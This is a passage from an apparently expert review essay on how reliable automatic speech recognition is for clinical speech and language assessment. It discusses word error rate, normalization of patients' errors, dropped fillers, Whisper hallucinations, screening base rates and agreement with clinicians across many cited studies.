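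The objection is a good one, because a test can be reliable in one group and unreliable in another. Matheson gives the example of a bathroom scale, which can distinguish a brick from a feather every time, but this does not show that it can detect small differences between bricks.

Speech measures show the same pattern. Stark, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Microlinguistic Information Derived From Spoken Discourse*, recorded 23 people with aphasia and 24 people without brain damage, and repeated the recordings within two weeks. The reliability of mean length of utterance was .94 in the aphasia group and .66 in the group without brain damage. The standard errors were much closer, at 0.73 and 0.96 words. Most of the gap in reliability was due to people with aphasia differing far more from one another. If the speakers without brain damage had varied as much, the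 same error of 0.96 words would have given a reliability of about .89.

A developer who tests a tool on a mix of healthy people and severely impaired patients can report high reliability that won't hold among the borderline cases a clinic needs to sort. Clinicians would do better to ask for the tool's standard error, in words or points, among patients like their own.

### Speech varies before the software adds anything

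A score can be imperfect even when the transcript has no errors, because people speak differently from day to day. Boyle (2014), in *Test–Retest Stability of Word Retrieval in Aphasic Discourse*, recorded 12 people with aphasia in three sessions, two to seven days apart, with no treatment in between. A trained assistant transcribed the speech and Boyle checked the transcripts. Boyle required scores to correlate between sessions at .70 or higher for group research and at .90 or higher for decisions about a patient.

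Four measures met the clinical standard: words per minute, informative words per minute, the share of sentence-like units that contained a filler, and the share that contained a delay. Eight others, including the variety of words, were stable enough only for research.

Paraphasias met neither standard. For whole-word paraphasias, the correlations between sessions ranged from .38 to .63. On average, about 14% of sentence-like units contained one, and the smallest change that would stand out from error was 12 to 16 percentage points, depending on the sessions compared. Even if a typical patient stopped producing them entirely, the change would barely stand out from error.

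The counting method matters, though. According to Stark and colleagues, a later study by Boyle counted paraphasias per minute in ten people and found that counts of those related in meaning to the intended word were highly reliable when all the tasks were combined. Within single tasks, reliability ranged from .47 for describing one kind of picture to .94 for retelling a story. A clinician who has time for only one short picture description may therefore not get a reliable count.

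Automatic voice measures had a similar problem a few years ago. In *Repeatability of Commonly Used Speech and Language Features for Clinical Applications*, Stegmann, Hahn and colleagues (2020) tested features from open-source software on healthy people and people with neurological disease. Median reliability was between .02 and .55, depending on the task. Newer tools may do better, but this result is a reason to ask for repeat recordings before trusting any of them.

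Errors from automatic speech recognition (ASR) add to this natural variation. For example, a measure might have a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of .95 when a person checks the transcript. If uncorrected ASR adds random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability falls to about .86. That still meets the usual standard for research but no longer meets the one for individual decisions.

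### Rare signs hardly affect the word error rate

WER is a poor guide to errors in rare features of a patient's speech. Suppose a patient with aphasia speaks 2,000 words, six of which are paraphasias, and the software replaces three of the six with the words the patient meant to say. These normalization errors halve the paraphasia count but add only 0.15 percentage points to the WER (three errors in 2,000 words). A tool's WER would rise from 3.60% to 3.75%, for example, which is too small a change for a buyer to notice.

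A researcher can often correct for this kind of error. If tests on aphasic speech showed that the software fails to record half of all paraphasias, the researcher could double the group's average count. With 100 patients who each produced six paraphasias, the doubled average would usually be within about 0.25 of the true average.

A clinician who doubled one patient's count would be taking a much bigger risk. If each of the six paraphasias has an even chance of surviving, there is an 11% chance that none or one will, giving a doubled count of 0 or 2, and another 11% chance that five or six will, giving 10 or 12. Although the correction is right on average, it is badly wrong for about one patient in five.

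### A correct total can hide wrong sentences

*Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* (Miner, Haque and colleagues, 2020) compared human transcripts of 100 therapy sessions with the output of Google's speech service. The mean WER was 25%, but individual sessions ranged from 8% to 74%. Current software would probably do better, but the pattern of errors is still instructive.

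The researchers checked how the software transcribed words linked to a standard depression questionnaire. Patients used these words 1,063 times. The software transcribed 852 of them correctly, missed 211 and inserted 178 that nobody had said. Its total was therefore 1,030, only 3% too low, although it had missed a fifth of the real uses.

Words from the group that included "death", "died" and "suicide" were spoken 103 times and appeared 104 times in the transcripts, but the software had missed 17 real uses and added 18 false ones. A researcher counting how often these words come up in therapy would get nearly the right answer, but a therapist searching one patient's transcript for "suicide" could miss the only time the patient said it.

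Clinicians also reviewed 20 of the sessions and marked 97 sentences about harm to the patient or someone else. The mean WER for these sentences was 34%, higher than the overall figure, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = .07). The median was 16%, so the software transcribed most of these sentences fairly well but got a few almost entirely wrong. It also preserved the meaning of the harm-related sentences better than that of other sentences, according to a measure that compares sentences by the meanings of their words.

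The case for caution rests on the few sentences about harm that failed completely, because the study does not establish that ASR is especially bad at such sentences. ASR transcribed "appeal" as "kill the schools". In a therapist's question about plans to "hurt yourself", it transcribed the phrase as "dirt yourself", and a program searching for questions about self-harm would probably have missed the question. Miner and colleagues concluded that ASR could help researchers study patterns of language in therapy but might not be ready to monitor the safety of individual patients. That seems right for the software they tested.

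### Some measures survive a poor transcript

The best evidence against a simple WER limit comes from patients whose speech is hard to understand. Multiple system atrophy is a progressive brain disease that doctors can mistake for Parkinson's disease, and it often causes marked dysarthria. For *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson’s disease*, Šubert, Tykalová and colleagues (2025) recorded 39 people with each disease and 39 healthy people talking in Czech for about two minutes on a topic they chose. Whisper's WER was 37.9% for speakers with multiple system atrophy, compared with 14.8% for those with Parkinson's disease and 13.6% for healthy speakers.

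Even so, automatic and manual analysis found differences between the same groups on the same measures. For grammatical words and repeated phrases, results from the two methods correlated above .79. To explain why, Šubert and colleagues give the example of "an" transcribed as "and". The mistake raises the WER, but both are grammatical words, so the share of grammatical words stays the same.

The correlation for sentence length was lower, at .60, because the software has to decide where each sentence ends. The automatic figures therefore account for only 36% of the variation in the manual ones. That can be enough to show that one group speaks in shorter sentences than another, but it's much too imprecise for a clinician to judge whether one patient's sentences have become shorter since spring. Šubert and colleagues leave open whether such a high WER would interfere with tracking patients over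 time.

The classifier used sentence length, variety of words, speech rate and pauses to distinguish multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease. Its sensitivity for multiple system atrophy was 77% and its specificity was 74%, so it missed about 9 of the 39 patients with multiple system atrophy and wrongly assigned about 10 of the 39 with Parkinson's disease to that group. The result is impressive from two minutes of badly transcribed speech, but a neurologist could not rely on it alone to tell a patient which disease they have.

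Barberis, De Clercq and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech*, obtained better results with Dutch speakers. They asked 62 people with aphasia after a stroke and 57 healthy people to describe a picture. Their speech recognition model, which they had tuned on the speech of older adults, had a word error rate of 24.5% for the people with aphasia whose transcripts they checked. Their classifier was right for 86.6% of all participants, correctly classifying 49 of the 62 people with aphasia and 54 of the 57 healthy people.

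This is weaker evidence for uncorrected transcripts than it first appears, because people corrected the drafts and marked the errors typical of aphasia. This manual work produced 10 of the classifier's 19 measures, including errors of meaning, invented words and grammatical errors. However, the software calculated the two most influential measures, speech rate and long pauses, by itself. These depend more on timing than on getting each word right, so they may well remain reliable when the transcript is poor.

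WER also varied widely around the average, from 1.3% to 54.9% across patients, and tended to be higher in more severe aphasia. Most of the people the classifier got wrong, however, had mild aphasia. Clinicians need the most help with these mild cases, since severe aphasia is usually obvious within a minute of conversation.

### Most positive results can be wrong

Even with perfect transcripts, most positive results can be wrong when few of the people tested have the disorder, as the figures for Samanta's classifier showed. Suppose a school district screens 1,000 children, 5% of whom have a language disorder, using a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

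| | Has the disorder | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Negative result | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 positive results (32%) are true. In a study where half of the children had the disorder, 90% of the same tool's positive results would be correct. A clinician who relied on that figure in a school could be about three times too confident in a positive result.

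The district could still use these results to estimate how common the disorder is. It knows that 14% of children tested positive, and that the test is positive for 90% of affected children and 10% of unaffected children. The estimate is therefore (14 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 5%, which matches the true rate. But the calculation doesn't show which 45 of the 140 children who tested positive have the disorder.

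The setting can also make a tool's positive results more reliable. About a third of stroke survivors have aphasia, according to Barberis and colleagues. If their classifier kept its accuracy among 300 stroke survivors, it would find 79 of the 100 with aphasia and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 200, so 88% of its positive results would be right. But the comparison group in their study was healthy, and some stroke survivors without aphasia speak slowly because of dysarthria. A classifier that relies on speech rate could flag many of them.

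### Mistakes differ in what they cost

In the school example, the tool makes 95 needless referrals and misses five children. A needless referral causes a family some worry and takes up a clinician's appointment, while a missed child may go without help for years.

The district could set the tool to flag more children. Suppose this raised sensitivity to 96% and lowered specificity to 80%. The tool would then miss two children instead of five, but it would make 190 needless referrals instead of 95. That is about 32 extra assessments for each additional child caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the waiting list is and how much early treatment helps, neither of which WER or overall accuracy measures.

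A child can be diagnosed correctly and still be given the wrong therapy target. If the draft transcript adds past-tense endings that the child left out, the clinician may conclude that the child has mastered them and work on something else. Twelve weekly half-hour sessions on the wrong goal would waste six hours of therapy. No second assessment checks the target before it affects the child, and a later transcript from the same software could repeat the error and seem to confirm the choice.

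### What review leaves behind

Clinician review reduces all of these risks, by an amount that depends on how many errors the reviewer misses. Errors that remain after review are called residual errors:

residual errors = initial errors × share the reviewer misses

A 2,000-word draft with a WER of 10% contains 200 errors. If a reviewer misses one in eight and introduces no new ones, 25 errors remain and the WER falls to 1.25%.

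The 25 errors that remain are probably not representative of the original 200. Suppose 10 of the original errors were normalization errors, the kind that hide symptoms. The reviewer misses six of those, because the sentences read well, and 19 of the other 190. Normalization errors have then grown from 5% of the errors to 24%.

Better software may not reduce the number of errors left after review. If a new version halves the initial errors to 100, but the reviewer comes to trust it and misses one in four, 25 errors remain, as before. A clinic therefore needs to know what share of errors its own reviewers miss, and it can find out only by having someone check a sample of reviewed transcripts.

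### Where the argument has limits

Even a large study can give a wrong result, because averaging over many people reduces random error but not errors that lean in one direction. Batchalign makes this second kind of error when it splits utterances, which it tends to do too often. If the true average utterance lengths were 10 words for healthy speakers and 9.5 for patients, the 8% and 4% shortfalls in its uncorrected drafts would turn them into 9.2 and 9.12. The difference between the groups would shrink from half a word to less than a tenth of a word. Recruiting 10,000 people would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

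The bias can also create a false difference between groups. Automatic speech recognition made nearly three times as many errors on speech from people with multiple system atrophy as on healthy speech, so a difference in any measure sensitive to those errors could look like a symptom of the disease. Šubert and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the whole analysis with manual transcripts. Research that skips this step may need a lower word error rate than some clinical uses do.

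Not every decision about one person needs a precise score. At a reliability of .80, a child who scores 65 is 20 points below a cutoff of 85, or about three standard errors. The noisier test is good enough to refer that child for a full assessment. A screening program could reasonably accept rough transcripts for scores that far from the cutoff. This would save the clinician's time for children who score in the 70s and 80s, whose transcripts someone should check against the recording.

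## Tests of automatic transcripts against expert transcripts

To decide which transcripts to check, a clinic needs to know what errors automatic speech recognition (ASR) makes and for which patients. Researchers study this by counting the differences between ASR and expert transcripts of the same recordings.

This kind of test can measure how often the software makes errors, on which words and for which speakers. It can't establish whether those errors would change a diagnosis, because nobody in the test makes one. A draft transcript that omits every "um" might not affect a diagnosis of severe aphasia but might invalidate an assessment of stuttering.

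### What counts as an error

Researchers usually clean both transcripts before comparing them. They remove capitals and punctuation, and often fillers, word fragments and repetitions. *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker with aphasia who begins a sentence "H- h- he he wanted to". After full cleaning this becomes "He wanted to", so software that dropped the false starts would get a perfect score.

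Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which version of a transcript they would want, and all six chose the fully cleaned one. That makes sense for someone dictating a message, but a clinician assessing fluency needs the original.

The audit's main results use the cleaned version. Mei and colleagues ran six ASR services on 6,185 AphasiaBank recordings of 321 people with aphasia and 216 without a language disorder. Rev AI did best, with a word error rate (WER) of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the comparison group. Microsoft's service did worst, at 17% and 9%. The researchers had also dropped every recording that contained a word ordinary spelling can't represent, so the audit left out many of the most distorted words.

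The Montreal master's thesis *Évaluation des systèmes de reconnaissance automatique de la parole* (Dupuis Desroches, 2025) also used AphasiaBank but kept disfluencies and distorted words in the reference transcripts. Whisper's WER was about 40% for people with aphasia and 25% for the comparison group. The two studies also divided and cleaned the recordings differently, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between their results comes from the disfluencies and distorted words. Still, a vendor could truthfully report Whisper's WER on AphasiaBank as either below 20% or about 40%.

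The word error rate (WER) also depends on how researchers average the results. Mei and colleagues pooled all the words in each group, which gives long recordings more weight. When they averaged the WERs of individual recordings instead, the figures rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. A clinic that uses short speech samples should probably expect the higher figures.

### Normalization errors

The clearest evidence on normalization errors comes from *Transformer-based LLM (WhisperX) vs Clinician Performance for Transcribing Speech Errors* (Parchure, Drachman and colleagues, 2025). The study compared the output of WhisperX, a program built on Whisper, with phonetic transcriptions by experienced speech-language pathologists, using 3,660 picture-naming responses from 21 people with aphasia.

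WhisperX matched the pathologists on 74% of responses. The pathologists' agreement with each other was above 80% but not perfect, so some mismatches may be on responses that experts would also dispute.

In 30% of the mismatches, the patient made a sound error and WhisperX wrote the target word. That is about 290 responses, or 14 per patient in a test of roughly 175 pictures. A clinician who scored the draft transcript would mark these responses as correct.

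Another 39% of the mismatches were similar-sounding words, such as "base" for "vase". If the patient had said "vase", this mistake would make a right answer look like a speech error. Hidden speech errors and falsely added ones partly cancel, so the total naming score could be roughly right even though dozens of individual answers were transcribed wrongly. WhisperX skipped the response in most of the remaining mismatches.

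WhisperX correctly transcribed 96% of the paraphasias that were errors of meaning but only 20% of those that were sound errors. An error of meaning, such as "table" for "bed", is still an ordinary word, but when a sound error produces a non-word, such as "wishdasher", the software tends to replace it with a real one. A clinician could therefore learn a good deal from the draft transcript about a patient's word choice but be badly misled about the patient's speech sounds.

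These results come from a conference poster, and the researchers used one of the smaller versions of Whisper. But a larger version also had trouble with sound errors. Dupuis Desroches measured the character error rate, which is calculated like WER but counts letters instead of words, and found it was 66% for words with sound errors and 25% for ordinary words. Part of the difference was unavoidable because some of the reference transcripts used phonetic symbols that ASR never produces.

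Even expert ratings can favor transcripts that normalize a patient's speech. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia*, Kollapally and Akes asked two speech-language experts to rate transcripts from four ASR systems from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Whisper scored 1 for grammar but 2.5 for accuracy and 3 for clinical usability. If a patient speaks in broken sentences, an accurate transcript should be ungrammatical, so a good grammar rating may be a warning sign that the system normalized the speech.

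All four systems also produced too few verbs relative to nouns, which a clinician could mistake for a symptom of the patient's aphasia. The test set contained only 21 minutes of speech, so these findings are tentative.

### Deleted disfluencies

Dupuis Desroches tested Whisper on about 307 hours of recordings from 476 people with aphasia. Whisper transcribed filled pauses, such as "um" and "uh", much less accurately than ordinary words, whether errors were counted by character or by word. Its error rate on filled pauses was 88% by character and 59% by word.

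Aphasia doesn't seem to be the main reason Whisper gets filled pauses such as "um" wrong. The character error rate on filled pauses was 87% for people without aphasia, almost the same as for people with it. Whisper tends to leave them out whoever is speaking, probably because it was trained on transcripts that people had tidied up. The groups differed more on grammatical errors, where the rate was 34% in the aphasia group and 14% in the comparison group.

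Deletions can make a patient seem fluent without raising WER much. If fillers and false starts make up 20% of a patient's words and the software omits them all but gets everything else right, the WER is 20%. Many people would consider that acceptable for difficult speech, but the transcript would contain no sign of disfluency.

Hwang, Jordan and colleagues, in *Evaluating ASR in a Clinical Context*, ran Whisper on psychiatric interviews with 59 French-speaking patients whom clinicians were assessing for risk of psychosis. The interviews averaged 49 minutes, and two trained assistants had transcribed them word for word. Whisper's average word error rate was 25% after standard text cleaning, and 17% when the researchers also removed the words Whisper most often left out.

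Hwang and colleagues attribute the 8-point difference to fillers, but fillers probably account for only part of it, because the filtering also removed common function words and single letters. Their list of 11 often-missing words also included "oui" and "non". In casual conversation these may be little more than noises of agreement, but when a psychiatrist asks whether a patient hears voices, "oui" or "non" answers the question.

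The study combined the patients' words with the psychiatrists', so it doesn't show whose words Whisper lost. This matters because only a patient's hesitations, such as "um", can be an important diagnostic sign.

### Hallucinations

Koenecke and colleagues documented hallucinations by Whisper in *Careless Whisper* (2024). In one of their examples, which Mei and colleagues repeat, a speaker described falling ill with "a fairly serious strain of viral something". Whisper transcribed this and then added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". A clinician reading such a transcript would find a nonexistent drug that the patient had never mentioned.

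Mei and colleagues followed up that work with a 2025 audit of speakers with aphasia, but it isn't an independent check because the same five researchers wrote both papers. They used automatic measures to pick out the 1,198 recordings with the most suspicious transcripts and examined these by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in Whisper's transcripts of 56 recordings, 53 of them of people with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of the recordings in the aphasia group, compared with 0.2% in the comparison group. They found no hallucinations in the transcripts from the other five services.

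The recordings of people with aphasia averaged only 39 seconds. At a rate of 1.2%, a ten-minute sample would have about a one in six chance of containing at least one hallucination if hallucinations were spread evenly. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers didn't examine every transcript. But hallucinations probably cluster in certain speakers, which would leave more samples without any.

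Most of these hallucinations would be easy to spot. Whisper produced text in a foreign language for 35 of the 56 recordings and material such as video captions or website text for 16. Only two transcripts contained a plausible continuation of what the speaker had said, which is the most dangerous kind of hallucination for a clinician because nothing in the text shows that it is an error.

Pauses seem to contribute to the hallucinations. Silence and other non-speech sound made up 30% of the average recording in the aphasia group and 18% in the comparison group, and recordings with more of it were more likely to produce hallucinations. Aphasia still raised the odds of a hallucination about 4.5-fold after the researchers adjusted for pauses, noise, age and several other factors.

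A separate experiment tested small edits to some of the recordings, such as adding silence at the end. The edited recordings produced 85 hallucinated transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the comparison group. Cutting long silences before transcription might therefore reduce hallucinations, but a clinic would need to keep the original recording to measure the patient's pauses.

### Which errors newer software has reduced

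The clearest improvement is that automatic transcripts now delete fewer disfluencies. Two changes helped: giving Whisper a prompt of fillers and other short words, such as "um", "hm" and "okay", and using CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper that the company Nyra Health tuned for word-for-word transcription. A newer general-purpose model was not enough by itself, since versions 2 and 3 of Whisper's large model performed almost identically in Dupuis Desroches's tests.

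The table shows character error rates for the speakers with aphasia.

| Kind of speech | Whisper large, version 3 | The same model with the prompt | CrisperWhisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| Filled pauses | 88% | 44% | 37% |
| Repetitions | 42% | 31% | 32% |
| Restarted phrases | 50% | 38% | 37% |
| Fragments of words | 73% | 69% | 66% |
| Words with sound errors | 66% | 64% | 65% |

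Both methods at least halved the error rate on filled pauses but barely changed the rate for words with sound errors. A clinic could reasonably use either method to prepare a draft for counting "um"s, as long as someone corrects it. Neither method would help much with a patient whose main symptom is distorted words.

Using the prompt with CrisperWhisper raised the model's overall character error rate from 28% to 34%, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a setting that helps one model will help another.

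Training on the right task can also greatly reduce errors. Davudova, Gruia and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, tested Whisper on a picture-naming task after stroke. The standard medium-sized model had a WER of 98% for patients and 91% for healthy people. The task was clearly part of the problem, as well as the patients' speech, since an answer of one or two words gives the software almost no context. After the researchers trained the model on naming recordings from both groups, its WER for patients fell to 26%.

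The training mostly helped Whisper recognize correct answers. Patients said the target word in 436 of the 524 test responses. The standard model missed the word in 286 of these, and the trained model in 39. In the other 88 responses, the standard model never wrote the target word, while the trained model wrote it twice. In one such error, a trained model wrote "comb" when the patient had said "comg".

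Two normalization errors in 88 responses is a low rate, and much more encouraging than the WhisperX result. But those 88 responses may include silences and unrelated words, which are less likely to be normalized than a near miss like "comg". The standard model also had little chance to make this error because it rarely produced the target word.

The published error rates are probably out of date for the software clinics can buy now. Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023. Even a test of children's speech published in April 2026, described in the next part, used systems available before the paper's submission in July 2025. These studies are therefore a better guide to which errors to look for than to how often they now occur.

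### Which patients get the worst transcripts

Mei and colleagues found large differences between types of aphasia. These are the average WERs across the six services:

| Speakers | Average WER |
|---|---|
| Global aphasia (severe loss of speech and comprehension) | 30.5% |
| Broca's aphasia (short, effortful speech) | 21.5% |
| Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with poor comprehension) | 17.8% |
| Conduction aphasia (particular difficulty repeating words) | 15.9% |
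| Anomic aphasia (mainly difficulty finding words) | 11.7% |
| No language disorder | About 7% |

The ranking of the services also changed with the type of aphasia. Whisper was third best for people with anomic aphasia but worst for people with global aphasia. A clinic that chose a service by its average score could therefore choose the wrong one for its most severely affected patients.

Pauses also lowered accuracy. With other factors held constant, each additional 10 percentage points of non-speech time added about 2 points to the WER. Background noise had a statistically significant but tiny effect. However, the recordings were very quiet, so this is weak evidence that noise would matter little on a busy ward.

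Word error rate tended to be higher for elderly speakers than for younger and middle-aged ones. It was about 5 points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, after adjustment for aphasia, age, education and features of the recording. Only 38 of the speakers were African American. Race is also a poor stand-in for accent or dialect because, as Mei and colleagues point out, not all African Americans speak African American English.

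Davudova and colleagues provide a more direct reason to worry about accents. They also trained Whisper to rate how impaired each patient's speech was, and tested it on 18 stroke patients. Patients it rated as impaired in fluency or speech sounds were more likely to speak English as a second language. The researchers expected this and counted it as evidence that the ratings were valid. But the software may have rated a foreign accent as impairment, and 18 patients are too few to rule that out.

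Dysarthria is still very difficult for general-purpose ASR. Davudova and colleagues tested their trained models on single words from seven people with dysarthria whose recordings were not in the training data. The best model, trained on computer-generated speech, had a WER of 73%. The models trained on stroke patients did no better, which shows that training on one group of patients doesn't guarantee accuracy with another.

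ASR is less accurate for children than for adults. Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues cite accuracy of about 99% for adults without speech disorders and 91% for typically developing children in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria*. They also cite a study in which training on the speech of autistic children raised accuracy from 69% to 74%.

A study published in April 2026 used ASR errors to measure how hard children with dysarthria caused by cerebral palsy were to understand. Five ASR systems transcribed recordings of 20 children, and 168 adults listened to the children, wrote down what they heard and rated how easy each child was to understand. For four of the systems, accuracy correlated strongly with the listeners' accuracy. The medium-sized version of WhisperX matched the listeners' transcripts best, while Google's system matched their ratings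 best. The accuracy of the fifth system, Wav2Vec2, correlated only weakly with the listeners' accuracy and ratings.

A transcript full of errors can still be useful if the software makes more errors with children whom human listeners find harder to understand. A clinician could then use the number of errors to estimate how well strangers understand a child. But the transcript would be a poor basis for assessing the child's grammar, because a strong correlation between software errors and listeners' difficulty doesn't mean that the words are right.

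Accuracy depends on the setting as well as the speaker. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings*, Yu, Vergez and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's speech recognition service on about 4,000 utterances from home care patients. The word error rate (WER) was 26% for clinicians' visits and 19% for phone calls with research assistants, although the audio quality was similar.

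WER was higher for visits than for calls partly because visits contained more short utterances. Utterances of four to eight words had a WER of 39% and made up 35% of utterances in visits, compared with 25% in calls. By a rough calculation, this difference accounts for only about 2 points of the 7-point gap, so other features of the conversations probably mattered more.

The study also left out utterances of fewer than four words. In a home visit, these would include answers such as "no", "twice a day" and "it still hurts". Since WER rose as utterances got shorter, transcripts of these answers may well have been the least accurate.

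### ASR compared with typing in real time

All these tests compare ASR with a careful transcript, which few clinicians have time to make. Fox, Israelsen-Augenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of expedited transcription methods for school-age children’s narrative language*, compared ASR with real-time transcription by a person, which is quicker than careful transcription.

One study used 42 stories told by children aged 7 to 11 with developmental language disorder. Seven speech-language pathologists and seven trained transcribers each transcribed six stories in real time, and Google's ASR service transcribed all 42. The researchers scored every transcript against a reference transcript.

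Google's transcription service was significantly more accurate than the human transcribers. The transcribers made more errors the faster a child spoke, while the software's accuracy didn't change. The software's transcripts also gave more reliable scores on several standard measures of children's language.

This is good evidence for using ASR in place of live typing, even with 2021 software. It doesn't show that ASR is better than a pathologist who can replay the recording. Better overall accuracy also doesn't mean that the software preserved the children's grammatical errors. Normalization errors, where the software corrects a child's grammar, are harder to notice than half a sentence missed by a tired typist, because they leave no gap in the transcript.

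### Whether WER reflects clinical impact

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of word error rate (WER) as a guide to clinical harm. In one example, a patient says "there is some extra bleeding" and the transcript reads "there isn't some extra bleeding". One of the five words is wrong, so the WER is 20%. Leaving out "some" would give the same WER but would hardly matter.

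The researchers collected 298 patient utterances, each paired with its ASR transcript. Of these, 123 came from phone calls in which an automated agent questioned real patients after cataract surgery, and 175 came from mock primary-care consultations. Google's service transcribed the phone calls, and Deepgram's transcribed the consultations.

Two clinicians read each pair along with the preceding lines of conversation. They judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and rated the effect as none, minimal or significant. In one of their training examples, a patient says that an eye is "not painful, just a bit gritty", but the transcript records it as painful, which counts as significant. In another, the transcript wrongly suggests that an occasional smoker also vapes, which counts as minimal.

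The clinicians gave the same rating to 79% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 54% agreement, mainly because most of the errors had no clinical impact. Most disagreements were between "none" and "minimal". The clinicians then met and settled on a final rating for each pair.

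WER and the other standard measures correlated only weakly with these ratings. Those designed to compare the meanings of sentences did somewhat better than WER, but none reliably distinguished harmless errors from serious ones.

The researchers' choice of pairs limits what can be concluded from these results. They excluded perfect transcripts and added some bad ones, so the average WER was about 51%. The utterances also averaged only about 11 words, so one wrong word could change the WER a lot. The study is strong evidence that WER can't identify which sentences are dangerous. It didn't test whether an ASR service with a lower overall WER makes fewer dangerous errors, which may well be true.

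Ellis and colleagues then tried to automate the clinicians' judgment. They gave pairs of transcripts to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to rate the clinical impact of the errors. Another program repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions to improve its ratings, with an especially heavy penalty for calling a serious error harmless. The researchers used 248 pairs for this process and kept the other 50 for the final test.

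The model agreed with the final ratings on 90% of the 50 test pairs, with a kappa of 0.82. One clinician's original ratings agreed with the final ones on 94% of the pairs and the other's on 80%, so the model performed about as well as a clinician. With only 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 82% to 96%. The researchers also appear to have divided the data by utterance, so the same patient's words may be in both the development and test sets.

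Six of the ten authors work at Ufonia, which supplied the cataract calls and makes the automated agent used in them. Ufonia has a commercial interest in an automatic way to show that its transcripts are safe. The researchers have published their code and the ratings of the mock consultations, so others can check that part of the work, but Ufonia's recordings remain private.

Both raters were ophthalmologists, well qualified to judge the cataract calls, but 59% of the pairs came from primary care. A family doctor might have rated some of the errors in those pairs differently, and an opinion from outside the company's field would have made the results more convincing.

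The rating scale is a problem for speech assessment because the model's final instructions are to treat a missing "um" or "uh" as having no clinical impact. That rule is sensible for checking whether an eye is healing, but a speech-language pathologist assessing fluency would need nearly the opposite. We can therefore infer very little from the 90% figure about how well the model would judge transcripts for screening speech disorders. Someone would have to collect new ratings from speech-language pathologists and test the model again.

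Even then, the model could only help evaluate ASR software before a clinic uses it. It needs an accurate reference transcript to compare with the automatic one, and in routine care the clinician usually has only the recording and the automatic draft.

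## Tests of automatic annotations and diagnoses against clinicians' judgments

A careful listener can usually tell from a recording which word a patient said. It is harder to tell whether a child's "s" was slightly wrong, or whether saying "bowl" for "ball" is an error of sound or of meaning. Experienced clinicians often disagree about such cases, so when software disagrees with a clinician, the software isn't necessarily wrong.

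The fairest way to judge how well software matches a clinician's labels is to compare that with how often clinicians agree with each other. Software that matches a clinician on 78% of a patient's errors is doing nearly as well as a second clinician would if two clinicians typically agree on 80%, but badly if they agree on 98%.

### A pronunciation score compared with three clinicians

*Harf-Speech* (Azad, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic tool's scores for Arabic pronunciation with clinicians' scores. A person reads a sentence aloud, and the software converts the recording into phonemes (individual speech sounds), lines them up with the expected ones and gives a score from 0 to 5. Three speech-language pathologists, each with at least eight years of experience, independently scored 40 recordings on the same scale.

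The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical scores and falls if they rank the recordings differently or if one is consistently stricter.

| Measure | Between pairs of clinicians | Between the software and the clinicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | .846 to .922 | .659 |
| Same score | 54% to 69% | 36% |
| Within one point | 85% to 95% | 77% |
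| Average difference | 0.39 to 0.56 points | 0.79 points |
| Correlation between rankings | .63 to .88 | .36 |

The software did worse on every measure than the two clinicians who agreed least, so Azad and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of its scores as comparable to agreement between experts. The comparison may even favor the software, since an average of three ratings is usually easier to match than one person's. Its intraclass correlation with the individual clinicians ranged from .555 to .672.

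Recalibrating the software may be an easy way to fix part of the problem. Its ordinary correlation, which ignores a constant difference between raters, was .791, well above its intraclass correlation. For the clinicians, the two figures were almost the same. The software therefore probably uses the scale differently from the clinicians. But recalibration would not change the order in which it ranks the recordings, and clinicians need that order to be right to tell whether a patient's speech has improved.

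The tool had a higher intraclass correlation than Microsoft's commercial pronunciation service (.593). This gives a clinic some reason to prefer the tool over Microsoft's service, but not to let it replace a clinician's rating.

### Speech sound errors in children

A tool's overall agreement with clinicians can be close to the clinicians' agreement with each other and still hide a problem. *Usefulness of Automatic Speech Recognition Assessment of Children With Speech Sound Disorders* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognition on 30 Korean children aged three to seven with suspected speech sound disorders. The children named pictures from two standard tests. Two speech-language pathologists transcribed each word independently, and a third person settled their disagreements.

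In a sample of the recordings, the two pathologists agreed on 95% of the sounds in one test and 94% in the other. The software agreed with the final transcripts on about 92% and 91%. The main measure for diagnosing these disorders in South Korea is the percentage of target consonants each child said correctly. On this measure, the software's intraclass correlations with the pathologists were .984 and .978.

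On the first test, the software and the pathologists disagreed on 30% of the consonants that children had mispronounced, which are the ones that matter most, and on about 4% of those they had said correctly. In the most common type of disagreement over mispronounced consonants, the software recorded the sound the child should have made, which is a normalization error in a single sound. Six times, for instance, a child left the "l" out of *ttalgi*, the Korean word for strawberry, and the software recorded it anyway.

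The intraclass correlations were still high, partly because some errors canceled out in the totals and partly because the children differed so much from one another. But the software's scores averaged about 2 percentage points too high on both tests, and a small difference was enough to change some children's results. The first test has norms for 27 of the children, and eight of them fell into a different severity band when the software did the scoring. Seven of the 27 scored no more than one standard deviation below the average for their age according to the software, compared with four according to the pathologists, so at least three children looked closer to typical than the pathologists had judged.

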